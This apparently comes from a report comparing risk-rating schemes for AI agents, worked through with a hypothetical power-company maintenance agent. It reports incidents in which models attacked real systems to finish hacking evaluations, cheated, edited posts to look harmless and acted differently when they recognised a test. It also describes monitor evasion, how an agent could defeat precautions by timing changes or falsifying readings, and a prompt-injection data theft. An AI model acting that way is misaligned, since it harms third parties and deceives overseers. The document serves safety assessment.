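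Propensity counts only the cases in which a system was able to act. If the other agents never had the chance to join, that favours the smaller denominator, but any that could have looked for the board and chose not to belong in the count as well. One agent set up the board and a successor gave out jobs to the others, so the attack was also not 700 separate decisions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes it as an offshoot of the agents' joint effort to cheat on the evaluation. One agent's decision to attack made others more likely to attack, which a formula that treats runs as independent would miss.

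Anthropic's search for incidents gives an even wider range. In about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, it found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run per 69 million transcripts. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. It found six of the seven runs, or one per 23,500 transcripts. In the recreated incident, Mythos 5 attempted severe harm about four times in five. All three rates may be accurate, but they describe different situations, and the first comes mostly from work that offered little opportunity for an attack.

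### Exposure in another form

An overall attempt rate has the same structure as the average harm from a random fault. If a share wᵢ of a system's tasks puts it in situation i, and it attempts harm there with probability rᵢ, the overall rate is

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

As with exposure, a rare situation contributes little to the sum, however dangerous it is. Suppose an agent does a million tasks, ten of which give it an opportunity to cause irreversible harm. If it takes all ten and behaves perfectly otherwise, its overall rate of misbehavior is 1 in 100,000. A company that lowered the risk value because of this figure would repeat the mistake of grading an attack by how rarely a car is on a level crossing.

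The weights may explain why OpenAI and AISI rank the same two models in opposite order. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, both overall and in simulated browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI simulation, monitoring flagged 34 serious cases for Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Astra may well be safer for office work and more dangerous when a hacking task seems impossible to solve by the rules, and a single propensity figure for each model would hide that difference.

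Developers can avoid the averaging problem by measuring propensity only in the dangerous situation. They can then multiply this attempt rate per opportunity by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an agent attacks in 8 percent of opportunities, roughly Astra's rate after the added instruction, and 30 percent of its attacks succeed, the risk of a successful attack is 2.4 percent per opportunity. Over 100 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one success is about 91 percent. The instruction made each run much safer, but an agent that keeps meeting the same opportunity is still dangerous.

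AI developers can reduce a model's attempt rate and then measure it again, whereas a carmaker cannot reduce exposure, such as the time that drivers spend on wet roads.

### When a model recognises the test

Developers cannot let a model attack real people as a test, so they have to simulate the dangerous situation, and the model may notice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines AISI's July incident. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 and other models from a summary of the work so far and simulated the responses from the outside world. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks, but the researchers think this improvement may be partly because it suspected more often that its alignment was being tested, which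 generally leads models not to attack.

Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured attack rate, because a model that believes its victims are simulated may expect no harm from attacking. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model might therefore attack in real use even if its measured rate is zero, or attack less often than a measured rate of 30 percent suggests. Evaluators cannot correct for either error without knowing what the model believed.

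A model's stated beliefs are not enough to predict whether it will attack. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5, when asked, described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

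Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later withdrew that claim. Mythos 5 had often stated this belief despite plenty of contrary evidence, and in Anthropic's experiments it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to dissuade. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. To learn what a model will do, evaluators have to watch it act under varied evidence, because an interview alone would have made Mythos 5 look far safer than it was.

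### Tests without safeguards

AISI and Anthropic ran these tests without the filters that normally block hacking. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped much of what Astra did, and Anthropic found that its filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents it studied. The published rates therefore overstate how often these models would cause harm in ordinary use.

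They are still a sensible measure of propensity, for the same reason that car engineers leave safety mechanisms out when they grade a hazard. A developer could multiply the attempt rate by the share of attempts that get past the filters, but only if the two are independent. Anthropic found a case where they were not. Some of its monitors read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the faulty reasoning that encouraged the attack also led them to classify the situation as unreal. Cox's objection to multiplying terrorism risks applies here too, since the product is too small when the factors rise together.

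Monitoring can also fail if a model tries to deceive the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning, though mostly in tests where they were told to try.

### Low rates and high stakes

A low attempt rate is also hard to establish by testing. If a model makes no attempt in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For the 44 clean runs in AISI's July tests, treated as if they came from one model, that limit is 6.6 percent. To show that a model attempts harm in fewer than one in a million opportunities, developers would need about three million clean runs, all in situations like the dangerous one.

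That last condition is probably harder to meet than the number. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the company's own incidents. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation or real. AISI built its 100 scenarios after the incidents had shown which situation to test. Single cases of good behaviour are even weaker evidence. In one incident, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

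The measured rates also concern a particular kind of misbehaviour, in which the model is trying to complete its assigned task. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model had pursued other goals or tried to evade oversight, and AISI attributes the deception in its own incident to persistence with a difficult task. EVITA's "small benefit" in these cases was a solved exercise. A reckless system may reveal its propensity in a test because it has no plan to hide it, though the agent in AISI's incident did edit its earlier posts to look harmless once someone challenged them. A system with its own aims would have a reason to behave well in any test it recognised, so its measured rate could be zero.

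High and low attack rates should therefore be treated differently. If a model attacks in 80 percent of runs, a company has good reason to restrict it before other models with the same feasibility ratings. A rate of zero should lower a model's risk value only if the developers can show that they tested the dangerous situation, ran it often enough, and kept the model from recognising the test. Developers would then assume that a model is willing to attack until they have evidence otherwise, just as Breier and Hou propose that carmakers assume a hardware attack will work until they have evidence that it won't.

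## One AI hazard rated under three schemes

The power company has to decide what its maintenance agent may touch before anyone knows how willing the agent is to cause a blackout. Its engineers could rate the hazard the way carmakers rate a fault or an attack, or by the sources of risk named in the EU's code for AI developers. The rating differs between the three schemes, and so do the precautions that would lower it. The inputs are assumptions for illustration, except for figures that come from tests.

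### Rated as a fault

A long blackout can kill people who depend on heating or medical equipment, so its severity is S3. A bad change to the control software would cause such a blackout only when the grid is short of reserves, because otherwise the remaining power stations can cover the loss. Exposure is therefore the share of time when reserves are short. If that is 5 percent, mostly on cold evenings, exposure is E3. If in 95 percent of cases operators would reverse the change before anyone was hurt, controllability is C2. The class numbers add up to 8, so the grade is ASIL B.

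Two precautions would lower the grade. The company could bar the agent from changing live systems whenever it expects a shortage. If unforeseen shortages took up less than 1 percent of the time, exposure would drop to E2 and the grade to A. Operators could also practise restoring power by hand until they prevented harm in at least 99 percent of cases. That would change controllability to C1, which alone would also lower the grade to A. Together, the two precautions would lower it to QM.

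Other precautions leave the grade at B. Engineers grade a hazard without counting safety mechanisms, so an automatic check on each change does not lower the grade. On a strict reading, neither does requiring an engineer to install each change. Switching to a model that makes fewer mistakes doesn't lower it either, because the actual failure rate is not an input to the grade.

A misaligned agent could get around both of the precautions that do count, by planting a change that takes effect on the next cold evening and by falsifying the readings that operators rely on. Exposure would then effectively be E4 and controllability C3, so a hazard the company had brought down to QM would belong in D.

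### Rated as an attack

The agent has a risk value of 5 because the impact is severe and the effort is only 1 point. The value falls only if the company withholds access to live systems and also withholds either documents or tools.

Banning changes during shortages leaves the value at 5, which is right, because the agent could plant a change beforehand that takes effect during a shortage. Training the operators also leaves it at 5, unless the engineers lower the impact from severe to major, which would make it 4. They could justify that only if the agent could not reach the operators' manual controls.

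### Rated by capability, propensity and deployment

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A blackout caused by a misaligned agent would probably fall under loss of control.

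The chapter requires developers to look at a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of such risks. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives hacking skill and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of capabilities, and misalignment with human intent and unreliability as examples of propensities. Affordances are what a deployment allows a model to do, for instance through its tools or the absence of a human check.

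The Code treats these as things to examine and does not turn them into a score. One way to combine them is to estimate the chance of at least one successful attack in a year:

P = 1 − (1 − r × s)ᵐ

Here r is the agent's propensity to attack at each opportunity. The success rate s depends on the agent's capability and permissions, and m, the number of opportunities in a year, depends on the deployment. Suppose the agent has 50 opportunities and attempts an attack in 1 percent of them, and 30 percent of attempts succeed, as in AISI's Cooling Tower test. P is then about 14 percent.

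The table shows the ratings for six versions of the deployment under each scheme. The assumed success rate is 3 percent for attempts without access to live systems, and 1 percent if the agent also lacks the confidential documents.

| Change to the deployment | Rated as a fault | Rated as an attack | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 5 | 14% |
| Developer retrains the model to attack a tenth as often | B | 5 | 1.5% |
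| No access to live systems | B | 5 | 1.5% |
| No access to live systems or confidential documents | B | 4 | 0.5% |
| No changes during expected shortages | A | 5 | 14% |
| Operators can restore power by hand in 99% of cases | A | 5 | 14%, with less harm |

Limiting the agent to five opportunities a year would also reduce the chance to 1.5 percent. But if the agent behaved well only in tests and attacked at every opportunity in real use, the retraining would not help. The yearly chance would be close to 100 percent with access to live systems and 78 percent without it.

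### How the schemes compare

The fault rating is the least reliable against an agent that adapts, because the agent can influence both exposure and controllability. The feasibility rating does not depend on timing, and it already assumes that the attacker takes the easiest path. It will be wrong if the engineers overlook a path, or if the company switches to a stronger model and keeps the old scores. Propensity is the weak input in the yearly estimate, so engineers should calculate the estimate twice, once with the measured attempt rate and once with a rate of 100 percent.

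Of the three, the yearly estimate best separates safer deployments from riskier ones, but only if its inputs are roughly right. The feasibility rating is 5 both for an agent that can change live systems and for one that cannot. The fault rating distinguishes deployments but ranks them in the wrong order if the agent is misaligned. It improves when changes are banned during shortages, though such an agent can evade the ban, and stays the same when the agent loses access, which would hinder it.

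Exposure is by far the easiest input to measure, because the company's own records show when reserves were short. Controllability requires realistic drills, and the success rate requires a copy of the company's systems and many runs of the agent. Propensity is the hardest to measure, because testers would need about 300 runs without an attempt to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to confirm the improvement from retraining. In all of these runs, the agent would have to believe the situation was real.

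The schemes also lead engineers to different precautions. Under the fault rating, they would prepare for manual restoration, which is sound whatever causes the blackout. Under the feasibility rating, they would focus on the easiest path, but closing it would mean withholding documents that the agent needs for its work. The yearly estimate lets engineers compare precautions by cost, because a tenfold cut in r, s or m has the same benefit. They can also see from it who can reduce each factor, since the power company controls the permissions and the number of opportunities, but usually only the developer can retrain the model.

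### What developers' thresholds count

Most AI developers' policies start with what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks capabilities in a few areas, including hacking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

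In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold thus assumes that the model has access, but the power company decides what access an agent gets. An agent built on Astra would be rated Critical in every row of the table.

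In this framework, propensity matters mainly for safeguards, and OpenAI has interpreted its safeguard requirements narrowly. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed OpenAI had left out required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach High for hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only if the model can also operate independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Fortune notes that the models in the Hugging Face attack reportedly worked on their own for days. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that hacking is the only category that triggers these safeguards. A capable agent with little hacking skill but full access to a power station's controls would not trigger them.

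In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* already has risk tiers for loss of control.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets "capability or usage" thresholds. Its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The power company's agent may well meet all three conditions, and taking away its access would remove one of them. But the threshold also requires that the system could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, and a single blackout almost certainly would not do that. Anthropic expects the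 threshold to apply mostly inside AI companies for now, where models could tamper with the training of their successors, and perhaps later to governments and other high-stakes settings.

An agent either meets a threshold or doesn't, so a threshold cannot rank two agents that both meet it. Anthropic no longer ties each level to a fixed set of safeguards. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, which may at first rest on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or sabotage. Together, these kinds of evidence cover all three of the EU Code's sources, but Anthropic's policy does not specify how to weigh them.

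### Risk estimates in words and numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds such an argument from separate claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rewrites the argument as a sum of products, one for each type of misalignment. For known misalignment, the first factor, the chance that it exists, is high because Anthropic has observed it. The chances that it would cause serious harm and that the safeguards would fail are both low.

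The result depends heavily on what "low" means. If it means 10 percent, the product is about 1 percent. If it means 1 percent, the product is about 0.01 percent. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these labels how large the change was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

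Probabilistic risk assessment replaces such words with numbers. The 2025 model of AI-assisted hacking multiplies the chances of success at each step of an attack. It also covers the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much harm they do, and it relies on expert estimates for its inputs. For a misaligned agent, experts would have to estimate the probability of an opponent's choice, which is the weakness the National Research Council found in the bioterrorism assessment.

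Suppose three experts put the agent's attempt rate at 0.01, 1 and 100 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.15 percent, 14 percent and nearly 100 percent. The average, about 38 percent, matches none of the three estimates. Removing the agent's access to live systems lowers the chances to 0.015, 1.5 and 78 percent, so all three experts would agree that it makes the company safer. Expert estimates may therefore be good enough for choosing between precautions, even when they are too far apart to show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

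### Attack trees for AI agents

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) rates individual deployments, so its method is the closest to a TARA. Engineers rate the impact of an attack as low, moderate or high, then build an attack tree. For each step, they compare the attacker's skill with the skill required and judge how likely the step is to succeed against existing controls. They combine these ratings up the tree using EVITA's OR and AND rules, then multiply likelihood by impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

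Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a scenario where a developer uses it to run an online booking service. Eight of the nine harmful outcomes they identified had a high impact. In one of them, a customer sends a support email with hidden instructions that make the agent hand over other customers' data.

| Harm and cause | Controls | Risk |
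|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen by a malicious customer | None | 9 |
| | Network isolation for the agent's commands | 9 |
| | Approved list of email recipients, and filtering of links in the agent's output | 3 |
| Booking service overloaded by a competitor | None | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| Bookings corrupted by the agent's own error | None | 6 |
| | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

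Network isolation didn't help prevent data theft because the agent could still send the data by email, or hide it in an image address that the developer's messaging app would open automatically. An engineer can use these ratings, unlike a capability threshold, to decide which permission to change, but the ratings rest on expert judgement and coarse scales. The rating for corrupted bookings also uses the high impact of a deliberate attack, although Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of an accident on the same data as moderate. With a moderate impact, the risk would be 4 instead of 6 without controls, and 2 instead of 3 with read-only access.

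MATRA's list of threat sources includes human attackers and accidents but no misaligned AI, so an engineer would have to choose which of the two the power company's agent counts as. If it counts as an accident with a moderate likelihood, the blackout has a risk of 6, and effectively blocking the agent's access lowers that to 3. If it counts as a highly skilled attacker, the risk starts at 9 and the same block lowers it only to 6, because MATRA's matrix gives a sufficiently skilled attacker at least a moderate likelihood of success whatever the controls. Like the points table, this scale leaves little room to lower the rating for a very capable attacker, but here losing access does lower it.

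*ATAG* (2025), a method for applications made up of several AI agents, multiplies an agent's impact by the measured success rate of attacks on it. A measured rate is a better input than a verbal level such as "high". But ATAG estimates impact from the number of interactions an agent has, so it would rate an agent connected only to a power station's controls as almost harmless.

### Errors without strategy

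Exposure and controllability remain the right parameters for AI harms that neither people nor the system intend. In MATRA's corrupted-bookings example, a developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings and triggers refunds. There is no attack path to score. Because an error takes no effort, a feasibility rating would be high for every error, whether the agent makes it daily or once in a century.

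The formula for random faults works well for this case. Suppose the power company's agent makes 200 changes a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, which is about 7.3 dangerous errors a year. If 5 percent of them coincide with a shortage, and operators fail to prevent harm in 5 percent of those cases, an error hurts people about once in 55 years. Barring the agent from making changes during shortages is an effective precaution here, because accidental errors are not timed to coincide with shortages.

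Errors may depend partly on the situation, because a shortage produces unusual tasks and an agent may make more mistakes on those. If errors were five times as common during shortages, the harm would occur about once in 11 years. The company can measure this by recording the situation in which each error occurs, because an agent that makes honest mistakes has no reason to hide them.

Anthropic's documents differ on whether such errors belong in a misalignment assessment. An Anthropic risk assessment that put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible" included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the causes of harm. A later Anthropic document excluded "honest mistakes". Leaving them out makes sense if another analysis covers them, but otherwise the most ordinary way for an agent to cause a blackout gets no rating.

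### A mixed scheme

A company could rate errors by exposure and controllability, rate deliberate harm by feasibility, and meet the stricter requirement wherever the two differ. Both analyses would use the same list of harms and the same severity ratings, as the two car standards do. For the power company, only the error analysis would justify practising manual restoration, and only the attack analysis would justify removing access to live systems.

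Propensity would have a more limited role. A high measured attempt rate would raise an agent's priority, but a low one would count in its favour only if the test met the conditions for trusting a measured rate of zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* divides OpenAI's safeguards into similar parts: monitoring detects concerning behaviour, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures limit what a system can reach. A company that rated these parts separately could see, for example, that a deployment relied almost entirely on alignment.

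An engineer who wants a lower rating can abuse the mixed scheme by describing a hazard as an error and leaving out the attack. The company can prevent this by requiring both analyses for every severe harm. Reckless agents, such as those that attacked outside systems to finish a task in the incidents of 2026, belong in the attack analysis. Those agents showed no sign of hidden aims, but they belong there because they searched for routes and tried new ones when the old ones failed.

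### A target for the deployment

The power company still needs to decide when its precautions are good enough. It could set a targeted attack feasibility, which is the rating a path should have once the defences are in place. For example, it might require that no path from the agent to a blackout be more feasible than "low", so every path must score at least 20 points. Under the current points table, the company could meet that target by withholding documents and tools while the barrier to the live systems stayed weak. A target for the measured success rate would avoid this.

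Suppose the company accepts at most a 5 percent chance of a successful attack in a year, even if the agent attacks at all 50 opportunities. Each attempt must then have at most about a 0.1 percent chance of success. To show this, testers would instruct a model to attack a copy of the systems and would need about 3,000 independent runs without a success. At $168 each, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $504,000.

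Monitoring makes the target much cheaper to test. If the company catches nine in ten failed attempts and shuts the agent down after the first one it catches, the agent's overall chance of success stays below 5 percent as long as each attempt succeeds no more than about 4.5 percent of the time. Showing that would take about 67 clean runs and cost around $11,000, though testers would also have to confirm the catch rate with an agent that tries to avoid detection. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

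The target should also cover time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An agent that already has a working method could finish sooner. The power company could therefore require a delay of several hours before any change by the agent takes effect, and test whether the agent can bypass the delay. The company would keep the same requirement when it switched to a new model, but would have to repeat the tests.
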